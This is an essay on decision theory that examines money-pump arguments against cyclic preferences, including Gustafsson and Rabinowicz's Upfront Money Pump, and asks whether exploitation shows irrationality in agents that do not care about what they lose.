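# Money Pumps and Agents That Do Not Care About What They Lose

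## What is a money pump, and what is it meant to prove?

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knows the whole series in advance. Decision theorists (the philosophers and economists who study rational choice) use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. Their reasoning is that if an otherwise rational agent with such a pattern would knowingly pay for what it already had in some possible situation, the pattern must be at fault. The best-known of these patterns is a circle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

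Money-pump arguments are used not only against circular preferences but also to defend Expected Utility Theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty. According to this theory, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that a rational agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility, weighted by probability. Preferences fit this formula only if they satisfy four axioms, and it isn't obvious why a rational agent has to satisfy them. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to show why by building a money pump against violations of each axiom, though for the last he claims only something close to a money pump. He starts with circular preferences because philosophers have discussed them most.

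### Preferences that run in a circle

The terms used here are all defined by one relation, liking one option at least as much as another. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y but does not like Y at least as much as X. It is indifferent between them if it likes each at least as much as the other. It has a preferential gap if it likes neither at least as much as the other, as when someone cannot compare an apple with an orange. Preferences with such gaps are incomplete. Cyclic preferences are strict preferences that run in a circle of three or more options.

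Gustafsson's example of someone with such preferences is a woman choosing between coffee with one lump of sugar (A), two lumps (B) or three (C). She cannot taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, and when she cannot taste a difference she prefers less sugar, to keep her intake down. She therefore prefers A to B and B to C. But she can taste the difference between A and C, and she prefers C because it is sweeter. Each preference is sensible by itself, and she need not be confused or wavering about any of them.

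The sugar example is not unusual. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) describes several ways a person can acquire a cycle of preferences "without necessarily being ready for a psychiatric treatment". In one old example, everyone who walks across a lawn saves time, and one more crossing never makes a visible difference to the grass, so one more crossing always seems an improvement. Yet many crossings ruin the lawn, and no crossings at all would be better than that. Such cycles arise when someone compares options two at a time, in more than one respect, and some of the differences are too small to notice until they add up.

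### The dean and the three contracts

The first money pump in print, a story about academic hiring, appeared in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean has three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate holds an offer of A. He prefers A to B because the higher rank is worth more to him than $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference in pay is enough to outweigh rank.

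The dean has heard about these preferences and offers to replace A with C for a $20 bribe. The candidate pays, then pays another $20 to replace C with B and another $20 to replace B with A. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is offering him C again.

In the 1955 version, a Mr. S. pays a "cynical department head" bribes of $25 each to switch to a job he prefers. He has paid two and is about to be asked for a third. Davidson and colleagues also criticized Mr. S.'s preferences without relying on the bribes, because whichever job he picks, he prefers another one. But the image that lasted was of a man paying to go round in a circle, and the name "money pump" followed ten years later.

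The pump needs only one payment. If the dean made the first two swaps free and charged for the last, the candidate would still end up with his original contract and less money. Call this outcome A-minus. Gustafsson calls it a souring of A, meaning an option just like A except that it is certainly worse in some dimension the agent cares about. The candidate will make the last swap only if he prefers A-minus, not just A, to B. To ensure this, Gustafsson assumes Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, which says that if an agent prefers X to Y, he also prefers some souring of X, perhaps a very slight one, to Y. Without this premise, the candidate could escape the pump by insisting that he prefers A to B but would not pay even a cent for the difference.

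### How foresight stops the simple pump

The candidate in the story treats each offer as the last he will get. His only mistake may be not looking ahead, so his loss is poor evidence that his preferences are irrational. The dean may also know which offers are coming when the candidate does not, and losing money to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. So the argument has to be about an agent who knows the whole series of offers from the start.

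Such an agent can use backward induction, predicting its choice at the last decision first and using that prediction at each earlier one. Suppose the candidate knows that the dean will offer C for A, then B for C, then A-minus for B, and that the dealing ends as soon as he refuses. At the third offer, he would choose A-minus over B. Accepting B at the second offer therefore means ending up with A-minus, while refusing means keeping C. Since he prefers C to A, he presumably also prefers C to A with money missing, so he would refuse. At the first offer, accepting means ending up with C and refusing means keeping A. He prefers C, so he makes that one swap and stops, having paid nothing.

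By the 1990s many philosophers thought that foresight protects an agent from money pumps. Frederic Schick had remarked that a person who sees what is in store for him need not act as if he wore blinders, and Rabinowicz had also argued that foresight blocks the pump. Then, in the autumn of 1997, Rabinowicz found a pump that works on agents with foresight. It has three rounds, and a persistent exploiter repeats any refused offer in the next round. In the last round the agent accepts whatever it is offered, because it prefers each possible offer to what it then holds. Looking ahead to this, it sees that refusing early only delays the swaps, and that its first choice is in effect between ending up with A-minus (if it accepts) and B (if it refuses). It prefers A-minus, so it makes all three trades and pays.

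This pump relies on a questionable assumption. To work out what would happen after a refusal, the agent must assume that it would go on choosing rationally. But according to the theory, the refusal would itself have been irrational, so it is unclear why the agent should trust itself to choose rationally from then on. If it does not, the predictions behind its earlier choices may be wrong, and the reasoning for those choices fails.

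### The Upfront Money Pump

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) removed the weakness by reversing the order of the offers and putting the payment first. They called the result the Upfront Money Pump. The coffee drinker example makes it easiest to follow.

She holds A, the cup with one lump. A trader will make her at most three offers, and trading ends as soon as she accepts one. He first offers her A-minus, in which she keeps her cup but gives him a coin. If she refuses, he offers to swap her cup for B, with two lumps. If she refuses again, he offers to swap it for C, with three. If she refuses that as well, she keeps both the cup and the coin. She knows all of this before the first offer.

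The first offer looks absurd, since he is asking her to give money away. But she reasons from the end:

1. At the third offer she would hold A and could have C. She prefers C to A, so she would swap.
2. At the second offer, refusing would therefore not leave her with A. It would leave her with C. Her real choice is between B and C, and as she prefers B, she would take B.
3. At the first offer, refusing would leave her with B. Her real choice is between A-minus and B. If the coin is small enough, she prefers one lump and a lost coin to two lumps. So she pays.

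She ends up with A-minus when she could have kept A for free by saying no three times. She loses the coin because she looks ahead. A short-sighted drinker would refuse to give money away, refuse B because she prefers A, and then swap A for C at no charge.

This pump improves on the 1997 pump because the drinker has to assume less about herself. At each of the three points, backward induction recommends accepting, and accepting ends the trading. So she never has to predict how she would behave after a lapse. She only has to be rational, and trust herself to stay rational, at points she can reach without having done anything irrational. The proof goes by contradiction. Suppose that it is rational to refuse the first offer. Then at the second offer she still trusts herself. Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational too. Then she expects to choose rationally at the third and take C.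 But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer was not rational after all. Hence she would take B at the second offer. But she prefers A-minus to B, so refusing the first offer was not rational either, which contradicts the first supposition. Rationality therefore requires her to accept the first offer and pay. A money pump is called forcing if, as here, rationality requires the agent to go along at every step and does not merely permit it.

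The same construction works for a circle of any length, with the exploiter asking for a small payment first and then offering the other members of the circle one by one. The exploiter can also extract a large sum. Suppose the drinker's preferences survive small differences in price, so that she still prefers each option to the next one round the circle when it costs a cent more. Then the exploiter can plan a long series of offers in which the last is C for one cent, the one before it B for two cents, the one before that A for three cents, and so on back to a first offer of A for $1,000,000.02. Reasoning by backward induction, she accepts that first offer. Some critics had complained that pumps might extract only trifling amounts, but Gustafsson replies that any payment for what one could have kept for free is enough, because the exploitation signals irrationality, whatever the sum.

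### What the argument assumes

Six premises carry the argument from the drinker's coin to the conclusion that her preferences are irrational.

- The agent reasons by backward induction, at least at points it can reach without having chosen irrationally.
- What it is rational to choose at a given point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, and not on options that are already gone. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
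- It is irrational knowingly to pay, in a currency one cares about, for what one could have kept for free. This is the Principle of Unexploitability, which Gustafsson describes as the main assumption of money-pump arguments.
- Whoever prefers X to Y also prefers some souring of X to Y (the continuity premise that made the candidate willing to pay for the last swap).
- The series of offers is possible.
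- There is no rational luck. If certain preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The possibility premise is a substantive assumption. Gustafsson discusses a case from the philosopher John Broome about a man who can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. He prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, but when the choice is between home and the mountains he goes to the mountains, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences do not form a circle, since "home when the alternative is Rome" and "home when the alternative is the mountains" are different options. Suppose he also prefers the mountains to "home when the alternative is Rome". His preferences now form a circle, but nobody could ever offer him a choice between those two options, so no trader can build the pump. Gustafsson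 replies that the man may reasonably care about the cowardice, but not about the list of alternatives itself. A trader can offer him a choice between "home without cowardice" and the mountains, which makes the pump possible again. This reply depends on a view about which differences a rational person may care about. Someone who wanted a purely formal theory of preference, with no claims about what people should care about, would need a different reply.

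The last premise makes the argument a claim about whether an agent is rational. Hardly anyone will meet a trader who tries to pump them, and a person with cyclic preferences may well never lose money because of them. Gustafsson accepts this, and he doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects or that acyclic ones are useful. He treats the pump as a test. On his view, it does not matter whether anyone ever runs it, because whether an agent is rational should not depend on whom it happens to meet.

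The argument is a criticism of the structure of the drinker's preferences, not of her decision to pay. Gustafsson accepts that paying at the first offer seems rational given those preferences, because A-minus is the best she can get. She cannot keep A because she would trade it away at the next opportunity, and she would do that because her preferences run in a circle.

Another way out is to drop the assumption that she must follow her preferences at each point. On Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent may adopt a plan and carry it out even when it would choose differently without the plan. The drinker resolves at the start to refuse every offer, carries out that plan, and keeps her cup and her coin. Gustafsson asks how she can refuse C when it is in front of her and she prefers it to A. If she still prefers C, all things considered, then refusing it goes against everything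 she cares about, which is irrational. If adopting the plan has changed her preferences so that she no longer wants C, she has escaped by giving up her circle of preferences, as the argument concludes she should. If she has made herself unable to accept, she has used an option that the original set-up did not include. And if she cares about keeping to her plan for its own sake, Gustafsson holds that this is irrational too, because whatever reasons she had for the plan no longer apply by the third offer. This last reply is the most contestable of the four, since it again rests on a judgement about what a person may care about. Rabinowicz's objection is milder. He accepts that a resolute agent avoids exploitation, but holds that rationality does not require anyone to be resolute.

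Rabinowicz also distinguished two claims: that an exploiter can take money from an agent with cyclic preferences, and that this shows the preferences to be irrational. In 2000 he defended the first and doubted the second. He thought that if cyclic preferences are irrational, someone would have to show it by other means. In Gustafsson's version, the Principle of Unexploitability and the ban on rational luck connect the two claims, so a critic who accepts every step of the drinker's reasoning can still resist the conclusion by rejecting either of them.

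The drinker's reasoning also assumes that she would rather have the coin than not. If she does not mind losing it, A-minus is not a souring of A, and the Principle of Unexploitability does not apply, because it covers only payments in a currency the agent cares about.

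## Is losing something you do not care about a sign of irrationality?

According to Gustafsson, losing something you do not care about is not a sign of irrationality. He writes in a note that "there's no special relationship between money and rationality" and that people who do not prefer having more money do nothing irrational when they freely lose it. Money in a money pump stands for anything the agent would rather keep, and the wording of the Principle of Unexploitability restricts it to losses of such things.

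### What the principle forbids

The principle forbids an agent to follow a certain plan when four conditions hold. For the coffee drinker who pays a coin to keep her one-lump cup, they are these:

1. A-minus is a souring of A, and so worse in some dimension she cares about.
2. She prefers A to A-minus.
3. She has two plans available. One leaves her with A, and it is the only plan that amounts to walking away from all the trader's offers. The other leaves her with A-minus.
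4. She knows what series of offers she faces.

Because of its third condition, the principle covers only agents that give a trader something for nothing. A simpler rule would count an agent as irrational whenever it ends up with a soured option and could have had the unsoured one. Gustafsson considers a scheme, taken from John Cantwell, in which an agent with cyclic preferences ends up with a soured version of A, B or C whatever it does. He declines to use it because an agent that starts with A may finish with B-minus, and then it has not paid for what it already had, since the trader had to part with B. He also thinks the simpler rule is too broad, since in some cases with infinitely many trades it would count clearly rational preferences as irrational.

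If the drinker did not mind losing the coin, the first two conditions would fail, though the third and fourth could still hold. The trader would still make a profit at no risk, but that makes no difference because none of the four conditions concerns his profit. When a scrap dealer takes away a broken fridge that its owner wants to be rid of, he gains something, but nobody would call her a victim, because she loses nothing she cares about.

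The trader's motives do not matter either. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, imagines an ice-cream seller, Mr Whippee, who might be a kindly old man. He wants people to get the ice cream they like, and he lets them decide how small a fee to pay. Dougherty still considers the customer Jones's trades irrational, since they leave her worse off financially and "better off in no respect". This verdict assumes that Jones cares about her finances. If she does not, being worse off financially means only that she has less money.

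People debating whether such arguments apply to artificial agents usually speak of "dominated strategies". A strategy is dominated if an alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in no such respect. This definition is broader than Gustafsson's principle because it does not involve a trader or walking away. But it too counts only what the agent cares about, so for an agent that does not care about money, keeping the coin does not dominate giving it away.

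Gustafsson's note cites pages 462–464 of his 2013 paper, *The Irrelevance of the Diachronic Money-Pump Argument for Acyclicity*, where he also attacks cyclic preferences without using trades. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, rejects that paper's main conclusion but agrees that the irrationality does not depend on losing money. In Piper's view, Mr. S, the job candidate in the 1955 story, would be choosing irrationally whether or not he let himself be pumped, because his choices are inconsistent. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, likewise takes the 2013 paper's view to be that being open to exploitation is "indicative, not constitutive" of the defect.

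Levy compares this with what the philosopher David Lewis said about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them all. Lewis thought the problem with being open to a Dutch book is that you hold two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. He thought it beside the point that a bookmaker might take all your money, since there are few such bookmakers and you can refuse to deal with them.

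If the loss is only a symptom, an agent could have the defect without the symptom, as a patient can be ill without a fever. An agent with cyclic preferences that does not mind losing money might still be irrational, but someone would have to show this in another way. It is then also fair to ask whether agents without the defect ever give their money away.

### Two people who do not mind losing a dollar

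Suppose Nora has the coffee drinker's cyclic preferences over one lump of sugar (A), two (B) and three (C). But she is indifferent to money, and only to money. Other things equal, she does not mind having a dollar less, and the dollar would never have bought her anything she wants. She cares about taste and sugar as much as the coffee drinker does.

The trader runs the Upfront Money Pump on her, asking for $1 at the first offer. She reasons backward from the end, as the coffee drinker did, and sees that refusing leads to B, while accepting leaves her with A and without the dollar. She prefers A to B, so she has to accept.

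That last step relies on her preferring A without the dollar to B. In the coffee drinker's case, Gustafsson needed Unidimensional Continuity of Preference to establish the corresponding preference, and the price had to be small enough. Nora's case doesn't need that premise, because Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. Nora does not care about the dollar, so A with it and A without it are the same outcome, and she prefers both to B. She would therefore accept even if the trader asked for a million dollars.

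She has lost nothing she cares about. The first offer is even a good one for her, because she pays a dollar she does not want and the trading ends while she still has A. Otherwise, she would go on to choose B.

Paul is just as indifferent to money, but his preferences are well-ordered, meaning that they are complete (he has no preferential gaps) and transitive (if he likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, he likes X at least as much as Z). He prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. He would keep A at both the third offer and the second, so accepting the first offer leaves him with A and no dollar, and refusing it leaves him with A and the dollar. These outcomes are equally good to him, so he may do either.

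If Paul happens to accept, he and Nora both end up with a one-lump cup and no dollar, though each could have kept the dollar by saying no three times. An onlooker who saw only the payment could not tell which of them had cyclic preferences. Paul's preferences are not cyclic and are consistent with Expected Utility Theory, so anyone who takes the payment as a sign of irrationality has to explain what is irrational about him.

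| Preferences over the cups | Minds losing the dollar? | Cup after refusing the first offer | What rationality says about paying | Loses something cared about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic (the coffee drinker) | Yes | B | Must pay | Yes |
| Cyclic (Nora) | No | B | Must pay | No |
| Well-ordered, A best | Yes | A | Must refuse | No |
| Well-ordered, A best (Paul) | No | A | May do either | No |

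An agent's cyclic preferences determine what happens after a refusal, and the agent's attitude to money separately determines whether the payment is a loss. Only the coffee drinker violates the Principle of Unexploitability, because only she both has cyclic preferences and wants to keep the dollar.

### Does it matter that Nora has to pay?

Nora and Paul still differ, because she must hand over the dollar and he merely may. This difference extends beyond the example. Someone with well-ordered preferences who refuses the first offer will end up with whichever of A, B and C he likes best, which is at least as good to him as A. So if he is indifferent to money, he can never prefer A without the dollar to what he would get by refusing, and rationality never requires him to pay.

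So someone who reasons correctly, knows the series and still turns down the first offer does not have Nora's preferences. But no number of payments would show that someone does have them, since Paul could make every one of those payments too.

Having to pay is therefore a real consequence of the cycle. But the money-pump argument was supposed to use a loss to show that the cycle is a fault. Without a loss, the argument needs another premise to get from "Nora has to accept" to "Nora is irrational".

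One candidate is the economist Peter Hammond's principle of Normal-Form Consequentialism. As Gustafsson states it, an agent follows a plan if and only if it would choose the result of that plan in a direct choice among the results of all the available plans. Nora violates this principle. Accepting at once and refusing three times both leave her with A, so under the principle either both plans are permissible or neither is. Yet she has to follow the first and may not follow the second, because the second would require her to turn down C when she holds A, although she prefers C. She therefore counts as irrational under Hammond's principle even though she has lost nothing.

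It is a much stronger premise than Gustafsson's own, as he points out, and it isn't obvious that Nora should accept it, since she may have no reason to mind that one route to A is closed when another is open and just as good. Johanna Thoma, whose objection Gustafsson discusses, argues that Hammond's principle and backward induction depend on different views of what an agent is trying to achieve. Backward induction makes sense if the agent aims at each moment to get what it most prefers at that moment, whereas Hammond's principle makes sense if the agent's aims are fixed by its preferences over everything open to it at the start. Gustafsson replies that one can hold an agent to both standards. They never conflict for agents that conform to Expected Utility Theory, and he takes a conflict for anyone else to show that the person is irrational.

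This reply will satisfy someone who already accepts both standards, but someone who accepts only the first has no grounds to criticize Nora, because she always does what she prefers at the time.

### Is the loss bad for someone who does care about money?

The coffee drinker minds losing her coin, so all four conditions of the principle hold for her. But a stronger doubt applies even to her. She prefers A to A-minus when she compares them directly, but she also prefers C to A, B to C, and A-minus to B. So she can get from A to A-minus by a series of changes, each of which she regards as an improvement: first a sweeter cup, then less sugar with no difference she can taste, then less sugar again at the price of a coin. It is unclear why she should reform her preferences because of the direct comparison, by which losing the coin is bad, and ignore the series, by which it is good.

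A simple example makes the doubt clearer. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Economists draw such attitudes as indifference curves, each joining the combinations of goods that an agent likes equally. If an agent is consistent and likes having more of both goods, its curves never cross. This person has two sets of curves, one for each price, and at every combination of apples and money a curve from one set crosses a curve from the other.

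An agent can sell an apple for $1 and buy one back for $2. She then has as many apples as before and a dollar less, though she minded neither trade. If she instead buys an apple for $1 and sells it for $2, she gains a dollar. If she buys four apples at $1 each and sells two at $2 each, she has two extra apples and the same amount of money.

She can reach any combination of apples and dollars by trading at these two prices. Let *a* be the number of apples she buys at $1 and *b* the number she buys at $2, counting sales as negative. Her holdings change by *a* + *b* apples and by −(*a* + 2*b*) dollars. For any *x* and *y*, she can change her holdings by *x* apples and *y* dollars by setting *a* = 2*x* + *y* and *b* = −(*x* + *y*). If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to her, it is worth both one apple and two apples, so the muddle extends to bread.

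So she seems to be implicitly indifferent between everything, much as ordinary logic commits someone who accepts a contradiction to every statement. She could then equally say that it would be better to make her preferences more consistent or less consistent.

I think most readers will feel that this goes too far. People with slightly inconsistent preferences do not generally seem indifferent between everything, and the person with two prices for an apple still prefers $2 to $1. The series of trades shows where a trader could lead her, but it would show what she prefers only if her preferences were transitive, and they are not. The coffee drinker's preferences are not transitive either, since she prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C.

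This removes the argument for universal indifference, but it does not yet show that the direct comparison is the one that counts. One reason to think it is that A and A-minus differ in only one respect, so the drinker can see which is better without weighing taste against sugar, or either of them against money. The series depends on two comparisons that do involve weighing. Comparing C with A weighs sweetness against sugar intake, and comparing A-minus with B weighs a little less sugar against a coin. The improvements in the series also cancel out, since the last cup has one lump, like the first. In the Upfront Money Pump the improvements never take place, because she pays at the first offer and never holds B or C.

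A further reason comes from comparing A and A-minus with the other options. Thomas Schwartz proposed a rule for choosing from a set in which every option is worse than some other, which Gustafsson calls the Uncovered-Choice Rule. It excludes an option if some available alternative is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. Suppose that the drinker, who prefers C to A, also prefers C to A-minus. Then the rule excludes A-minus, because she prefers A both to A-minus and to B, the only option to which she prefers A-minus. It excludes none of the other three. Although she prefers C to A, for instance, the rule does not exclude A, because she prefers A to B and does not prefer C to B. So, given her preferences, A and A-minus are not equals under this rule, whatever series of improvements might connect them.

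But an earlier rule of Schwartz's gives the opposite answer. It permits any option that belongs to one of the smallest groups such that nothing outside the group is preferred to anything inside it. Here the only such group contains all four options, because A is preferred to A-minus, A-minus to B, B to C and C to A. So the rule permits A-minus. Gustafsson mentions this result as a drawback. Someone who thinks the series matters as much as the direct comparison will disagree, and rejecting the rule because it permits A-minus would assume the answer.

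The case for the direct comparison therefore depends on the conviction that it is worse to have less of something one cares about when nothing else changes. This conviction is modest, and most people who care about money at all will share it. But it does not settle which of her preferences the drinker should give up. She could give up one of the three that form the circle. Or she could keep the circle and stop minding the loss of the coin, like Nora, so that the trader could no longer exploit her by taking coins. Strictly speaking, the pump counts against the combination of the circle and the wish to keep what the trader takes. Gustafsson gets from this combination to the circle alone by using Unidimensional Continuity, which guarantees that there is something she would give up in a trade.

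The same doubt applies to whether an agent would change its preferences in response to such an argument. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* lists several ways these arguments could affect an AI system or any other agent. One is that the agent has an incentive to reform its incoherent preferences. Losing her dollar gives Nora no such incentive. Another is that whatever produces the agent, such as deliberate design or selection for success, favors more coherent agents. This can happen even if the agent does not mind its losses. For example, a company will rewrite purchasing software that gives away the company's money.

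### A rock has nothing to lose

The essay *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* describes a dispute between Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who argues that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularize the arguments Thornley criticizes. Yudkowsky asked for "an example of something the agent actually does" that would be incoherent and yet not dominated. He complained that without one, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which no theorem about preferences can show to be incoherent because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that one can equally well describe a rock as indifferent between all options. On that description, its preferences are complete and it is not an example of incoherence.

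Nobody can exploit a rock on either description. It does not care how things go in any respect, so no option is a souring of any other, and a passer-by who chips a piece off it has not made it choose badly. Yudkowsky's complaint has some force here, since avoiding dominated strategies is no achievement for something that wants nothing. But Nora, unlike a rock, has strict, cyclic preferences about her coffee and acts on them. She is safe only from a trader who wants dollars. A trader who noticed that she prefers less sugar when she can't taste the difference might ask her to accept a few extra grains in her cup instead of dollars.

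## Can the exploiter always find a currency the agent cares about?

If an agent like Nora does not mind losing dollars, the usual answer is that the exploiter can take something else she cares about, such as time, effort or sleep. Gustafsson's argument allows this, because a souring can be worse in any way that matters to the agent.

### Paying in sleep

Suppose Nora cares about sleep, though still not about money. She holds a voucher for tomorrow's coffee with one lump (A). That evening, a trader rings her with the three offers of the Upfront Money Pump, but he asks for sleep instead of money. The first offer is that she keeps A and gets up ten minutes early to let in his delivery van. The second and third offers are still two lumps (B) and three (C).

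As before, she can see that refusing the first offer leads to B, so she compares one lump and ten minutes' less sleep with two lumps and a full night. Say she would get up as much as fifteen minutes early to have one lump instead of two. Then she accepts and loses ten minutes of sleep that she wanted and could have kept by saying no three times. All four conditions of the Principle of Unexploitability now hold.

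The long series that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use to extract a million dollars is less convincing when the trader is taking sleep. A trader could try to take a whole night from Nora minute by minute, but after giving up seven hours she won't want to give up the eighth, and the scheme fails once another minute matters more to her than a lump of sugar. This limits how much the trader can take, but the argument still works because it needs only a single loss.

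Nora could also respond by ceasing to care about sleep. In a 1993 paper, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected to money pumps, arguing that agents must be free to revise their preferences. Gustafsson replies that being able to escape by adopting other preferences does not vindicate the original ones. This reply is fair if Nora gives up part of her circle. But if she stops caring about sleep, her circle is intact and the trader has only lost a currency. He would have to find another, and how many times he can do this depends on how many things she cares about. A conclusion about every agent with cyclic preferences therefore needs some guarantee that the trader will never run out of currencies.

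### The premise that guarantees a price

Gustafsson's guarantee is Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, which requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, there is a souring of X, X-minus, such that the agent prefers X to X-minus and X-minus to Y. He takes the premise from the same paper by Hansson. The idea is that anyone who prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin, so they will still prefer X to Y after a small enough payment.

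The premise is meant to exclude an agent who avoids exploitation by preferring not to pay for anything. A coffee drinker like this prefers B to any A-minus the trader devises, so she turns down the first offer, takes B at the second and pays nothing.

Gustafsson considers this a trivial response to the money-pump argument. His reference for the response is a footnote in Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), whose main argument also relies on agents who are willing to pay. Ahmed argues that beliefs about causes have no special role in decisions, and he writes in the preface that his argument "consists largely of schemes for extracting money" from people who think otherwise.

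Online essays on decision theory often assume, without much argument, that the exploiter can always find a currency the agent cares about. In *Money pumping*, the exploiter charges "a tiny amount" for any trade that the agent finds advantageous. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* makes it an axiom that some sum of money is always small enough to subtract from the chosen options without changing the choice. A more cautious comment on *a confusion about preference orderings* lists the slightly worse but still preferred option as one of several assumptions behind a money pump, along with the assumption that the agent's past trades do not affect whether it wants the next one.

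### Someone who cares only about which painting hangs on the wall

The premise is easy to grant for people, because they care about many things and in fine degrees, but harder to grant for an agent with very few concerns.

Suppose Omar chooses the painting for the reading room of a club with three members, each of whom has given him a ranked list. One ranks the paintings A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. All three put a bare wall last. Omar is what Gustafsson calls a "dedicated democrat", someone who prefers one option to another if a majority does. Two of the three members rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so Omar's preferences form a cycle. (Condorcet described this effect of majority voting in 1785.) Omar cares only about what the majority prefers, so he is indifferent to every tradeable good except the paintings. He also doesn't mind a scratch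 or a cheap frame, because neither is on the members' lists.

A souring of A would be the same painting, but worse in some respect that Omar cares about. There is no such respect, so the premise is false of him. Gustafsson discusses whether a requirement of rationality can have consequences for what exists, and answers that sourings need to exist only as possibilities. But Omar has no possible sourings of A either, because he would be indifferent between A and any A-minus a trader could imagine, whether it came with a scratch, a fee or a sleepless night.

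If the premise were a requirement of rationality, Omar would violate it, but so would someone whose preferences are not cyclic. Suppose Petra does the same job for a club whose members all rank A first, B second, C third and a bare wall last, and she cares about as little as Omar does. Her preferences are complete and transitive. She gives the four outcomes the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 and ranks every gamble among them by its average, so she conforms to Expected Utility Theory. Yet she prefers A to B, and there is no souring of A for her either.

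I think this is a serious problem for treating the premise as a demand of rationality. Gustafsson aims to show that rational preferences conform to Expected Utility Theory, and Petra's do. She could satisfy the premise only by caring about more things, and it is hard to see why rationality would require that.

Gustafsson anticipates part of the problem, noting that the premise seems to rule out rational agents who care only about things that come in discrete units, such as money in its smallest denomination. Someone who cares only about how many whole cents she has prefers five to four. But every souring of five cents is four cents or fewer, so none of them is better than four.

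He suggests a probabilistic variant of the premise for such cases. If an agent prefers X to Y, there is a souring of X and some probability *p*, at least 0 and less than 1, such that the agent prefers a gamble to Y. The gamble yields X with probability *p* and the souring otherwise. The person who counts cents satisfies this variant, because she prefers equal chances of five cents and four cents to a guaranteed four cents. A trader who relies on the variant gets paid only some of the time but, as Gustafsson points out, still risks nothing.

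The variant helps when sourings exist but are too large. It does not help with Omar or Petra, because the gamble has to include a souring of X, and X has no souring for either of them. Omar does not mind a scratch on painting A, so he does not mind a 1% chance of one either.

### How small can a payment be?

An agent may care about money and still be unwilling to pay for a trade, if even the smallest possible payment is too large. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* defends this possibility. If a dollar is too much to pay for having A instead of B, the trader can propose a lottery in which the agent pays the dollar only with some small probability. The post objects that arbitrarily small probabilities need not exist either, since someone must have a physical way to produce them. Tossing a coin *n* times can produce a probability of 1 in 2 to the power *n*, so thirty tosses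 give about one in a billion. A probability of one in Graham's number, which is far too large to write out in digits, would require more tosses than anyone could ever make.

One suggestion in the discussion under the post is that the trader buy a cheap lottery ticket and the agent pay him a dollar if it wins. Someone objects that even a one-in-a-billion chance of paying may be too much, because only the agent can decide what it prefers. This seems right to me. The post also concedes that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between A, B and C. But when A and B are both free, the agent with preferences takes A every time, while the indifferent one might not. The agent with preferences would also keep swapping around the cycle any number of times if the swaps were free.

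The limits on coin-tossing barely weaken Gustafsson's version of the argument, because it requires only that a gamble be possible, not that anyone could carry it out. An agent can avoid his argument only by having no margin at all. The post allows for this too, suggesting that an agent might violate continuity outright.

Such agents can be quite ordinary. Imagine an admissions officer who ranks applicants by their exam marks and uses a local address only to break ties. If two applicants each have 70 marks, she prefers the local one, but if the local applicant's mark drops at all, she prefers the other. So lowering the local applicant's mark never produces an applicant she ranks between the two. Changing the address, the only other thing she cares about, doesn't either, because it is either local or not. She violates Unidimensional Continuity, but her rule is clear, many institutions use rules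 like it, and I don't see what is irrational about it.

She does satisfy the probabilistic variant. An applicant with 70 marks and no local address differs from the local one only in a respect she cares about, and is therefore a souring of the local one. She would prefer an even chance of either applicant to getting the non-local one for certain. She will not accept lower marks to get what she prefers, but she still prefers a higher chance of getting it.

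### Paying with a chance

Omar does not care about coins or scratches, but he too would rather have painting A for certain than a 99% chance of A and a 1% chance of a bare wall. A trader can therefore adapt Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's Upfront Money Pump by replacing its small payment with a gamble.

Painting A is on the wall, and an art dealer tells Omar in advance about three offers. The first is a draw from a bag of a hundred balls, one of which is black. If the dealer draws the black ball, he takes A away and leaves the wall bare, an outcome we can call N. Otherwise A stays. If Omar refuses the draw, the dealer offers to swap A for B, and if Omar refuses that, to swap A for C.

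Like the coffee drinker, Omar can see that refusing the first offer would lead him to B, so he is choosing between B and the draw. He agrees to the draw if he prefers its 99% chance of A and 1% chance of N to getting B.

Omar has now given the dealer a 1% chance of a free painting. He got nothing in return, and he could have kept A for certain by refusing every offer.

This result requires that Omar consider some outcome N worse than A, B and C, and that he still prefer the 99% gamble to B. The dealer can adjust the odds to meet the second condition. If Omar would accept up to a 5% chance of a bare wall to get A instead of B, any smaller risk will do.

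A longer series of offers makes the loss large. Suppose Omar prefers a chance of getting one painting to a chance of getting the next one round the circle, even when the first chance is only 99% as large as the second. If he doesn't get the painting, he has a bare wall. The dealer can then plan 300 offers. The last is a 99% chance of C, the one before it is about a 98% chance of B (99% of 99%), the one before that is about a 97% chance of A, and so on back to the first offer, which is about a 5% chance of A (0.99^300). By backward induction, Omar accepts the first offer, so he ends up with a bare wall about 95% of the time.

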